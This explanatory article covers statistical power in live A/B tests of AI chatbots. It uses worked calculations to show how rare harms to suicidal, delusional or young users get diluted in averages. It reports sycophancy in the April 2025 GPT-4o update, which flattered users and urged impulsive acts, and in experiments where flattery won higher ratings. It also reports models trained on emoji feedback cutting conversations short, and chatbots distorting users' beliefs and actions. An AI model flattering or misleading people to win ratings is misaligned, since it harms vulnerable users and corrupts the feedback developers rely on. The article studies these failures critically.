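# Statistical power for rare harms and vulnerable users in live tests of AI chatbots

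## What does a live model test measure, and what is statistical power?

A live test, or A/B test, gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the outcomes. Web companies use these tests for changes as small as the shape of a button, and Microsoft now runs 100,000 of them a year, according to *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025). Before a company replaces the language model behind its AI chatbot, it uses the same method to check whether a sample of real users, on average, like the new version better or use it more than the current one.

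Some chatbot users are in a suicidal crisis, some have delusions, and some are children. If these users make up a small share of the sample, a new version can treat them worse while every average across the whole sample improves. Whether the test would reveal this depends on its statistical power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Power depends on the number of users, how much the outcome varies among them, and the size of the effect, and it can be calculated by hand.

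### How a developer runs the test

OpenAI, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), set out how it reviewed new versions of ChatGPT at the time. Staff scored a candidate model on fixed sets of prompts, experienced testers chatted with it, and safety evaluations checked its answers on topics such as suicide. Only then did a small number of users receive it. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of usage, all in aggregate. (The company published this account after it withdrew an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, which had done well in such a test and turned out to flatter users.)

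Other developers collect similar outcomes. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned Meta AI users to one of three models and counted how often they put a heart emoji on a reply. In November 2025, xAI quietly sent a growing share of its traffic to early builds of its Grok 4.1 model. It also ran blind comparisons between pairs of answers, in which the new model beat the old one 64.78% of the time.

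None of these outcomes measures wellbeing. Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages, so that rate reflects the few who choose to react. A choice between two answers records a preference at one moment, not how a month of use affects a person. Usage data cover all users, but a rise in usage might mean that the chatbot has become more useful or that some people have come to depend on it too much.

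*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Microsoft's report on its coding assistant, describes how the developers ran live tests. For each test, they drew a fresh random sample from a small fraction of eligible users and split it equally between the versions. Each randomly assigned group is called an arm. Most tests ran for at least seven days so that differences between weekdays and weekends would not distort the result, and the developers checked that each arm had received its intended share of users. They then averaged each outcome for each user and compared these averages between arms.

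They also set conditions for release. A guardrail metric is a measure that a new version must not worsen by more than a set margin, even if it improves others. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, give an example from Spotify, where a test meant to increase the minutes of music people play uses the minutes they spend on podcasts as a guardrail. Outcomes that clicks don't record, such as whether a reply to a suicidal user was safe, need a grader, meaning a language model or a clinician who labels conversations or replies against a written rubric.

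### The average treatment effect

The comparison estimates the average treatment effect. *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (Xie, Chen and Shi, 2018) takes its definition from the statistics of causal inference. Y(1) is the outcome that a particular user would have with the new version, and Y(0) is the outcome that the same user would have with the old one. The effect on that user is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average treatment effect is the mean of this difference over all users.

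Nobody can observe the same person's outcome under both versions of a chatbot, so a live test assigns users to versions at random. The arms then differ only by chance in age, mood, reasons for using the chatbot and every other trait, including those the developer never recorded. The difference between the arms' mean outcomes is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average treatment effect, provided that every user in an arm gets the same version and that one user's version does not affect another user's outcome. A developer who swaps in a newer build halfway through the test breaks the first condition.

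In the Meta test, 0.1% of the baseline model's messages received hearts, compared with 0.128% for the model that Han and colleagues had trained hardest to win them. The estimated effect is 0.028 percentage points, or 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Han and colleagues report this as a 28% increase, which is relative to the baseline rate.

### False alarms, power and the minimum detectable effect

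Suppose that 10% of users give at least one thumbs-up in a week, and that a developer puts 14,400 users in each arm. Even if the two versions were identical, the arms' thumbs-up rates would differ a little by chance. The typical size of this difference is called its standard error. Each user counts as 1 or 0, so the variance is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, and the standard error is the square root of 2 × 0.09 / 14,400, or about 0.35 percentage points.

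By convention, the developer declares a difference only when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction, which here is about 0.69 percentage points. Two identical versions will show a gap that large in 5% of tests, so the test has a false alarm rate of 5%. Suppose the new version raises the share of users who give a thumbs-up from 10% to 11%. The observed gap will vary around one point from test to test and exceed 0.69 about 80% of the time, so the test has 80% power to detect a one-point effect. One point is therefore the test's minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect that a test of a given size detects with a stated power, usually 80%. The same test has only about 29% power to detect a half-point effect, so it would miss that effect roughly seven times in ten.

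Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, derive a general rule from the same reasoning. The threshold lies 1.96 standard errors above zero. For 80% of results to clear it, the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors higher, so the detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors. If σ² is the variance of the outcome, δ the effect to detect and n the number of users per arm, the standard error is σ√(2/n). Solving for n gives 15.68σ²/δ², which the authors round up:

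n ≈ 16σ² / δ² users per arm

In the example, 16 × 0.09 / 0.01² gives the 14,400 users. Because the rule divides by the square of the effect, halving the effect quadruples the sample. Detecting half a point takes 57,600 users per arm, and a quarter of a point takes 230,400. The rule works for comparing means in samples this large, but very rare outcomes need a separate calculation.

Tests of real products need samples of about this size. Kohavi and colleagues calculated in the 2025 paper that, on a website where 7.19% of visitors click, a test needs over 20,000 users per arm to detect a relative change of 10% and over 80,000 to detect one of 5%. Most changes to websites have even smaller effects, typically under 1%. The paper responded to a published test of 919 visits that had reported 55% more clicks from rounding the corners of buttons. Three repetitions, each with at least about two million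 users, found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. A test with little power can reach significance only when chance inflates the measured effect, so significant findings from small tests tend to be exaggerated.

Low power also makes a significant finding more likely to be false. Kohavi and colleagues showed in 2022 that the share of significant results that are false can be well above the 5% false alarm rate, because it also depends on power and on how many of the tested ideas work. If one idea in ten improves the product, a rate they attribute to Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, then 22% of significant improvements are false when power is 80%, and 53% are false when power is 20%.

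For a developer looking for harm, the opposite mistake is more serious: reading a result that is not significant as proof that nothing changed. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* warns against this. The Copilot team also checks the width of the confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, and delays release when it is too wide to rule out a deterioration. Without this check, almost every version, including harmful ones, will pass a guardrail metric that the test has little power to measure.

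### Users, conversations and messages

A harm rate means little unless readers know whether it is a share of users, conversations or messages. If 100,000 users each hold ten conversations with ten chatbot messages in each, and 100 of those users each receive a single dangerous message, a developer could truthfully report the rate as 0.1% of users, 0.01% of conversations or 0.001% of messages.

The choice of unit also matters to the test's design. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) distinguishes the randomization unit, which is randomly assigned to an arm, from the analysis unit, over which the developer computes the average. Most online tests randomize by user, but *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) notes that a service that cannot recognize returning visitors may have to randomize by request or page view. The test of software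 agents in *How can we assess human-agent interactions* (2025) randomized each new conversation separately. With that design, one person can use both versions, so nobody can tell which version caused a change that developed in that person over several weeks. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot deepens someone's delusions or dependence therefore has to randomize by user.

If a developer randomizes by user but counts messages as though each came from a different person, the simple formula understates the variance. Messages from the same user tend to have similar outcomes, since someone who gives hearts freely will give several. If each user sends m messages and the correlation between the outcomes of two messages from the same user is ρ, the variance of the arm's average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what the simple formula gives. In the extreme case, where all of a user's messages have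 the same outcome, a million messages from 200,000 people carry no more information than 200,000 messages from different people.

In the Meta test, Han and colleagues assigned users at random but treated each of the million prompts per arm as an independent trial. For the model with moderate training towards hearts, they found a 9.7% increase, with a p-value of 0.034 (the probability of a gap at least that large if the models did not differ). About 17% more variance would raise that p-value above the 5% threshold. At five prompts per user, a correlation of little more than 0.04 between prompts from the same user would be enough. The paper does not give the number of prompts per user, so the 9.7% finding is less certain than its p-value suggests. The 28% increase is much more secure, because the variance would have to be about nine times larger to make it non-significant.

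### Three kinds of rarity

How a developer can look for a rare harm depends on why it is rare. Some harms are rare because few users are at risk. Minors, or adults who have delusions, may be a small part of the user base. If one user in a thousand belongs to such a group, a test arm of 14,400 users contains about 14 of them, and running the test for longer mostly collects more messages from the same 14.

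Any user can end up in a rare situation. Someone who asked for recipes last week may write tonight about wanting to die. A longer test helps here because more of the same users will go through a crisis while it runs, though each crisis is still a small part of the traffic.

In other cases the prompt is ordinary and only the reply is unusual. Han and colleagues found that their most heavily trained model had begun to say goodbye for no reason, such as when a user typed gibberish or "ok". Replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Any message can set off a reply like this, so a million messages to each model would produce about 7,200 such replies from the old model and 28,000 from the new one. A developer can easily find the change by searching for "bye", but has to know to search for it.

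The harms at issue here often combine these kinds. A harmful reply, in the sense used from here on, is one that breaks the developer's written policy for a sensitive situation, as judged by a grader; it does not prove that the user came to harm. For a harmful reply to occur in a crisis, there must be a crisis and the chatbot must answer it badly, so the overall rate is a product:

rate of harmful replies in crises = rate of crises × rate of harmful replies within crises

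Suppose that one conversation in a thousand involves a crisis and that the chatbot gives a harmful reply in 5% of those. Then 5 conversations in 100,000 contain a harmful reply to a crisis. If a new version doubles the failure rate to 10%, the number rises to 10 in 100,000. This is a serious increase of five percentage points among crisis conversations, but only 0.005 points across all conversations.

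Both factors must refer to the same unit. Multiplying the share of users who have a crisis in a given week by the share of messages that break the policy does not give a meaningful number, and developers do not always publish both figures for the same unit.

The rate of crises may also differ between the arms. Random assignment makes the users alike at the start, but each model's replies then influence what its users write next. In the Meta test, the models trained towards hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to close conversations. Users of such a model might disclose suicidal thoughts less often. Its arm would then show fewer crises and fewer harmful replies, even though its users were in just as much distress.

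## How common are conversations that show psychosis, suicidal intent or emotional reliance?

OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania, suicidal intent, and emotional reliance. OpenAI describes emotional reliance as an attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The company wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the signs of each problem and the replies it wants from ChatGPT. Outside clinicians reviewed the guides.

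The table gives OpenAI's wording and percentages. The last column applies the percentages for users to ChatGPT's weekly users at the time, more than 800 million people, as Platformer did in *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

| What OpenAI estimated | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania" | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
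| Users: conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". Messages: "explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent" | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT" | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Adding up the last column would count some people twice because, according to OpenAI, some users show signs of more than one problem. The true total lies between 1.2 million, if the groups overlapped completely, and just under 3 million, if they hardly overlapped. Landymore's *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering* put the number of people confiding suicidal thoughts at 2.4 million, which is twice 0.15% of 800 million. The error may have come from adding the suicide and attachment groups together, which also gives 2.4 million.

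Dividing the share of messages by the share of users shows roughly how much of these people's use involves the problem. If the 0.07% of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania send the 0.01% of messages that show them, they each send, on average, one seventh as many of these messages as the average user sends in total. If the average user sent 70 messages a week, that would be ten. For emotional attachment the fraction is one fifth, or 14 messages.

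The suicide figures don't allow this calculation because OpenAI used different definitions to count users and messages. It counted users only if their conversations contained explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but the message count also includes implicit signs and suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of suicide with or without a plan. The share of users who show any sign of suicidal thoughts is therefore at least 0.15% and could be much higher.

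At these rates, an ordinary live test would include few such people. In a given week, an arm of 14,400 users, as in the earlier example, would include about 22 who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and about 10 who show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

### Signs, diagnoses and harmful replies

OpenAI estimated these rates from what people typed, so its system may flag a novelist drafting a scene or someone worried about a friend, and miss a person who hides their intentions. OpenAI acknowledges that the system has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, but does not report how many in its post. The flags alone therefore cannot establish whether a particular user is ill.

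The estimates also don't measure how common suicidal thoughts are among ChatGPT's users. Platformer cites a finding from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US charity, that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That figure covers a whole year, one age group and thoughts reported in a survey. OpenAI's 0.15% covers one week, all ages and only explicit signs of planning or intent, so the two are compatible even if many suicidal users never mention it to ChatGPT. Neither number shows whether ChatGPT makes people worse, since many of those flagged may have been ill before they used it.

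A weekly rate also doesn't show how many people are affected over a longer period. If 1.2 million people show suicidal intent each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they are the same people every week, to many times that, if they are different people. A longer live test would reach more people in crisis only if new people kept having crises.

The estimates cover how many users are in crisis, but not how often the chatbot gives them harmful replies. OpenAI estimated that its latest update cut harmful replies by 65% to 80%, but its post didn't give the rate before or after. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, so readers can't tell how many of the 1.2 million people received a harmful reply.

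OpenAI called the figures its best current estimates and warned that they "may change materially" as its taxonomies, methods and users' behavior change. It added that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. A lower estimate later could therefore reflect changed definitions rather than fewer users in crisis.

Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new rates. At the October 2025 rates, about 630,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, though nobody outside the company can check whether the rates have held. More recent figures concern the chatbot's behavior. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI said in October 2026 that its newer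 models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

### Risky patterns in Claude conversations

Researchers at the University of Toronto and Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). They examined how often conversations showed what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads a user to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values.

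The researchers used language models as graders so that no person had to read the conversations. A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger Claude model then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. On the reality distortion scale, the rating is mild if the chatbot fails to correct a wrong statistic, moderate if it validates questionable beliefs, and severe if it confirms delusions or supplies fabricated information. The graders also rated conditions that might make a person easier to influence, including vulnerability, emotional attachment and dependence on the chatbot.

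Severe cases were rare on every scale. The paper gives most of the severe rates as ranges, but the rate for action distortion, 1 in 6,000, comes from BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. The last column below is the number of moderate and severe conversations that the researchers grouped for closer study, divided by 1.5 million. The true rates could be higher, because the researchers may have left some conversations out.

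| What the graders rated | Severe | Moderate or severe (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.5% |
| Potential to distort value judgments | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.5% |
| Potential to distort actions | 0.017% | 0.9% |
| User's vulnerability | about 0.3% | 2.1% |
| User's attachment to the chatbot | over 0.01% | 0.3% |
| User's reliance and dependency | over 0.01% | 0.3% |

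Which problem looks most common depends on the severity threshold. Among severe cases, Claude distorted beliefs more often than actions. Among moderate and severe cases combined, distorted actions were more common, mostly because many people asked Claude to write their personal messages or make their decisions for them.

The risk was also concentrated in certain subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with about 5% of those about health and wellness. Software development made up around 40% of all conversations and had a rate below 1%, so an average over all of Claude's traffic understates the risk in these more personal subjects.

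Sharma and colleagues then looked for evidence that people had acted on what Claude told them. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, users regretted sending a message Claude had drafted or taking some other action it had shaped. They consider these rates a lower bound because people may regret an action only later, or never, and may not return to say so. Grader errors could make the rates too high or too low.

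The 0.076% in this table and OpenAI's 0.07% measure different things. OpenAI's figure is the share of users with possible symptoms. The Claude figure is the share of conversations in which the chatbot behaved in certain ways, which include giving invented facts to people in good health. OpenAI's estimates of crises are closer to the 0.3% of conversations with severe vulnerability, which covers acute crises and threats to safety, including abuse and financial collapse, though that figure is also a share of conversations rather than users.

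The graders' accuracy limits the precision of the rates. More than 95% of their ratings fell within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, but this counts "moderate" as agreement when the human chose "severe". The initial filter also discarded roughly one in ten of the conversations rated moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues say that their results are not high-precision estimates, and that rates for other chatbots will probably differ because the models and their users differ.

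### How the rates changed, and what users thought

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers studied longer-term changes using conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They sampled more than 500,000 of these from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

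Sharma and colleagues could not establish why the rates rose. People discussed risky subjects more often, but the rates also rose within those subjects. The increase coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months, whereas a change caused by the models alone should have appeared at once. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. And if better models made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people would have rated conversations to complain about them, so other kinds of conversation would make up a larger share of those rated. The trend therefore doesn't show that newer models are more harmful.

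In the same data, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This held whether the risk was to beliefs, value judgments or actions, and was consistent across subjects. The share was also above average where people had apparently acted on a distorted belief, perhaps because they still held it, but well below average where they had come to regret an action.

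A developer who compares two versions by thumbs-up ratings could therefore choose the one that tells people what they want to hear. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers compared different conversations and could not know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. They also tested a preference model, which developers train to predict which replies people prefer and then use to train chatbots. On 360 artificial prompts chosen to invite disempowering answers, picking the replies this model scored highest did not change the share of such answers much. Raw thumbs-up ratings seem to favor disempowering replies more than Anthropic's preference model does.

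### Minors

Children need protection even when nothing they write suggests a crisis, so a developer needs to know how many of its users are minors, which surveys can partly show. Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. Gizmodo's *64% of Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots* reports that 59% of them used ChatGPT and 3% used Claude. The United States has about 20 million people of that age, so 59% would be about 12 million ChatGPT users. Usage varies by country. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) found that 46% of teens in Brazil and 20% in France used chatbots daily.

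These surveys don't show what share of ChatGPT's weekly users are minors, and OpenAI's public figures only hint at it. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teens on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a single week, but doesn't give the total number of teens. OpenAI released its first report on teen use in October 2026. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026), nearly 1.2 million teens in one week had used a feature that illustrates concepts in mathematics and science. That is about 0.13% of 900 million users, which is a minimum, and the survey of US teens suggests that the true share is many times higher.

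OpenAI could calculate the share, at least roughly, because its system has estimated which users are under 18 and moved them to a separate version since August 2026, as OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains. The result would include any mistakes the system makes about age.

Researchers know more about how many young people turn to chatbots for help with their feelings. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12% of US teens said they had gotten emotional support from a chatbot. Mills Rodrigo's *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (2026) cites a panel of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, of whom 13.1% consulted generative AI for mental health advice. The rate was 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21, so it must have been well below 13% among minors, perhaps around 6% if the panel had equal numbers of each age. Most of these conversations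 probably involve no emergency, and a survey can't show how the chatbot replied.

OpenAI's 2025 estimates of psychosis, suicidal intent and emotional attachment are not broken down by age, so they don't show whether teenagers using ChatGPT are more or less likely than adults to show these signs. The teen-use report of October 2026 mainly concerned time and learning. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reported that fewer than 2% of teens chatted for more than three hours without a break. An average of under 15 minutes a day is compatible with a small group of very heavy users, who may be at greatest risk. InfoCom notes that more than 80% of teens with these long sessions had made at least one request related to learning, but one request could be a small part of a session that long.

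On the day OpenAI released its report, the non-profit Common Sense Media published an outside test, Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). It used more than 4,000 prompts and rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for anyone under 18. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert reached the parent. OpenAI replied that linking the accounts and activating alerts can take hours, and that most of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, yet none produced a timely alert. The test used scripted teenagers, so it can't show how often real ones have these conversations.

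### Checks from outside the companies

OpenAI counted its own users with its own definitions, and outsiders can't repeat the count without access to the conversations. Landymore similarly objected that OpenAI had used its own benchmarks to measure the claimed improvements in ChatGPT's replies. Greenbot's *OpenAI admits 1.2 million ChatGPT users discuss suicide weekly* quotes Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, as saying that people "deserve more than just a company's word" and that the company should prove its claims.

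Platformer welcomed the disclosure and hoped that OpenAI would publish updated data within six months or a year, to show whether the harms had become rarer. It also noted that the clinicians OpenAI consulted had disagreed about whether a reply was desirable in up to 29% of cases. Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, told Platformer that the company was exploring easier ways to connect users with professionals or an emergency contact. He also hoped that ChatGPT could use its memory of earlier conversations to understand how a person was struggling. Neither measure would provide the independent evidence that had been requested.

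Mills Rodrigo blames the gaps in public knowledge partly on "intentional opacity" at the large technology companies. Independent researchers have had to rely on conversations that users donate. Jared Moore, a doctoral student at Stanford University, and colleagues studied nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people with delusions linked to chatbots. They concluded that a user may start a delusion while the chatbot keeps it going. The Human Line Project, a Canadian organization, has collected almost 450 accounts of such cases. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, estimates that only about 5% of the conversations began with someone seeking therapy.

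Both collections include only people who came forward, so they can't show how common delusions are among all users. They do show how the companies' figures could miss cases. A delusion that builds up over thousands of messages may not stand out in a single week of ChatGPT data, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their study, which examines each Claude conversation separately, may miss it too.

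Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. It has written that the analyses AI companies publish often answer the companies' questions instead of those of independent researchers, and that public collections of conversations may not reflect how most people use AI. In spring 2026 it let three outside institutions choose the questions and design studies of Claude conversations. The studies used the same privacy-preserving tool as Sharma and colleagues, and Anthropic still controlled the tool and the data. According to Anthropic, its staff gave technical help and checked the proposals for legal risk, but did not steer them towards results that would reflect well on the company.

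## How can a test show improvement while some users are harmed?

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. Users in a live test had seemed to like the update, but it flattered people and told them what they wanted to hear, and OpenAI's review did not measure this. Even with the right measure, an average can miss harm to a small group. Average user ratings can also rise because some users like the behavior that harms them.

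### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. According to OpenAI, the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

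Before the release, the model did well on the fixed prompts and in the live test. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's experienced testers said that the model's behavior felt "slightly off", and some worried more about its tone and style. By OpenAI's account, none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

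OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good ratings because a few testers had a bad feeling about it. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced staff that something was wrong. The update flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by then and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

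The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes a November 2025 New York Times investigation into how OpenAI handled the update. According to the newspaper, a version labeled "HH" won the live tests because its users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved the release. OpenAI also reports that the live test favored the update, but says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and live tests overrule the testers.

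The Times also found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how much harm the update did, because The Decoder doesn't link them to HH, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had begun receiving emails about unusually intense conversations by March, before the update.

### A missing measure or too little data

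OpenAI wrote that its live tests lacked the right signals to show how sycophantic the model was. It did not publish the size of the test or say that the test had been too small. A larger test would probably have strengthened the case for release, because the test measured ratings and usage, and training on user feedback can raise usage a great deal. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) quotes a person who worked on GPT-4o as saying that such training had given daily use a "'wow' bump", well beyond a small, statistically significant one. The remark concerns GPT-4o in general and not the April test, but a test doesn't need a large sample to detect an effect that large.

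If OpenAI had measured sycophancy, a small test would probably have detected it, because the update changed replies to ordinary users. Suppose a grader had read one reply to each of 1,000 users per arm, and the share of sycophantic replies had risen from 10% to 15%. The standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 percentage points, so the test would have over 90% power. These rates are invented, but the public complained within days, so the real change was probably easy to see.

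The flattery may also have made people with delusions more certain of them. A small test might include only a handful of such people, so even the right measure would not have been enough to detect this. A developer with this problem needs more data about such people, but more data doesn't help a developer who lacks the right measure. In both cases, the test shows no sign of harm.

### How an average dilutes harm to a small group

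Suppose a new version affects only a group that makes up a share s of users, and changes their outcome by d standard deviations. Everyone else's outcome stays the same. The average over all users then moves by

s × d

Das, Lee and Sinha (2024) prove in *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* that, for tests at Amazon, the average effect equals the effect on affected cases multiplied by their average share, a relationship experimenters call dilution.

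OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users. If a new version lowered those users' satisfaction by half a standard deviation, a substantial loss, the overall average would fall by 0.0007 × 0.5 = 0.00035 standard deviations. The sample size rule from earlier, with its unrounded constant of 15.68, gives the number of users needed to detect this fall with 80% power:

15.68 / 0.00035² ≈ 128 million users per arm

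Two arms of that size would have included just over half of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025. With 14,400 users per arm, chance variation would be so much larger than the effect that the new version would have the lower average in only about 51% of tests. Even with a million users per arm, the test would have less than 6% power, barely above its 5% false alarm rate.

If the developer could identify the group's members and compare only them, the effect to detect would be the full half a standard deviation, which takes 15.68 / 0.5² ≈ 63 members per arm. The group makes up 0.07% of users, so finding 63 members among randomly chosen users means enrolling about 63 / 0.0007, or 90,000, users per arm. In general, if the group's share of users is s and its loss is d standard deviations, the test must enroll 15.68 / (s²d²) users per arm to analyze everyone, or 15.68 / (sd²) to analyze only the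 group. Analyzing everyone takes 1/s times as many users, so the advantage of analyzing only the group grows as the group gets smaller.

| Group's share of users | Users per arm, analyzing everyone | Users to enroll per arm, analyzing the group alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,300 | 630 |
| 1% | 630,000 | 6,300 |
| 0.15% | 28 million | 42,000 |
| 0.07% | 128 million | 90,000 |

The 90,000 figure is a best case. If the loss were a tenth of a standard deviation, the developer would need about 1,570 members per arm, and so 2.2 million enrolled users. If the developer measured satisfaction with thumbs ratings and only one member in ten gave any, even the half-point loss would require 900,000 users per arm, and the members who rated replies might differ from those who didn't.

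The developer also has to know which users have delusions. If half the people a detector flags have no delusions and the new version doesn't affect them, the effect among flagged users falls from half a standard deviation to a quarter. The test then needs four times as many flagged users, about 250 per arm. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement* (2024) notes that a company may have to include unaffected users because it can't tell who would be affected.

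At Amazon, Das and colleagues could identify affected cases by comparing the two models' outputs. If the old and new versions put a product's photos in the same order, the change can't have influenced that customer's visit. This method would rule out few cases in a chatbot test, because a new model words almost every reply differently. The developer has to look at the users instead, and what they write may depend on which version they have.

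LinkedIn, the professional networking site, tested job recommendations on members who were not actively looking for work. The better model led them to view and click on more jobs, so a separate classifier began to count some of them as active job seekers. Those members dropped out of the test, which biased the results. Chen, Liu and Xu (2018), in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments*, report that about 10% of the company's tests restricted to affected users once had some kind of bias. They still prefer such tests, having shown that including unaffected users always weakens the signal. A chatbot version that drew more people into delusional conversations could cause a similar distortion in a test limited to users flagged for such conversations. If the newly flagged users were milder cases, they would improve the average for flagged users in the arm with the harmful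 version.

The 128 million figure also applies only if nobody else is affected. If the other 99.93% of users became happier by a hundredth of a standard deviation, the overall average would rise by about 0.0096 standard deviations. A test with 169,000 users per arm would have 80% power to detect that improvement, and one with 128 million per arm would almost certainly detect it. The average would be correct, since the typical user did benefit. A gain of only 0.00035 standard deviations for everyone else would cancel out the loss, and beyond that point no sample size would make the harm show up in the average.

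### When harmed users prefer the harmful replies

In the examples so far, the harmed users have been less satisfied, but some harms raise ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed this for sycophantic replies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They found that 11 chatbot models affirmed people's actions 50% more often than human advisers did, then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total.

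In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. They randomly assigned each person either a sycophantic model, which endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, or a non-sycophantic one. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group did, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing. Yet they rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again.

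A developer running this experiment would choose the sycophantic model if the outcome were quality ratings, but reject it if the outcome were willingness to repair the relationship. Both differences were statistically significant, so a small sample could not explain either decision.

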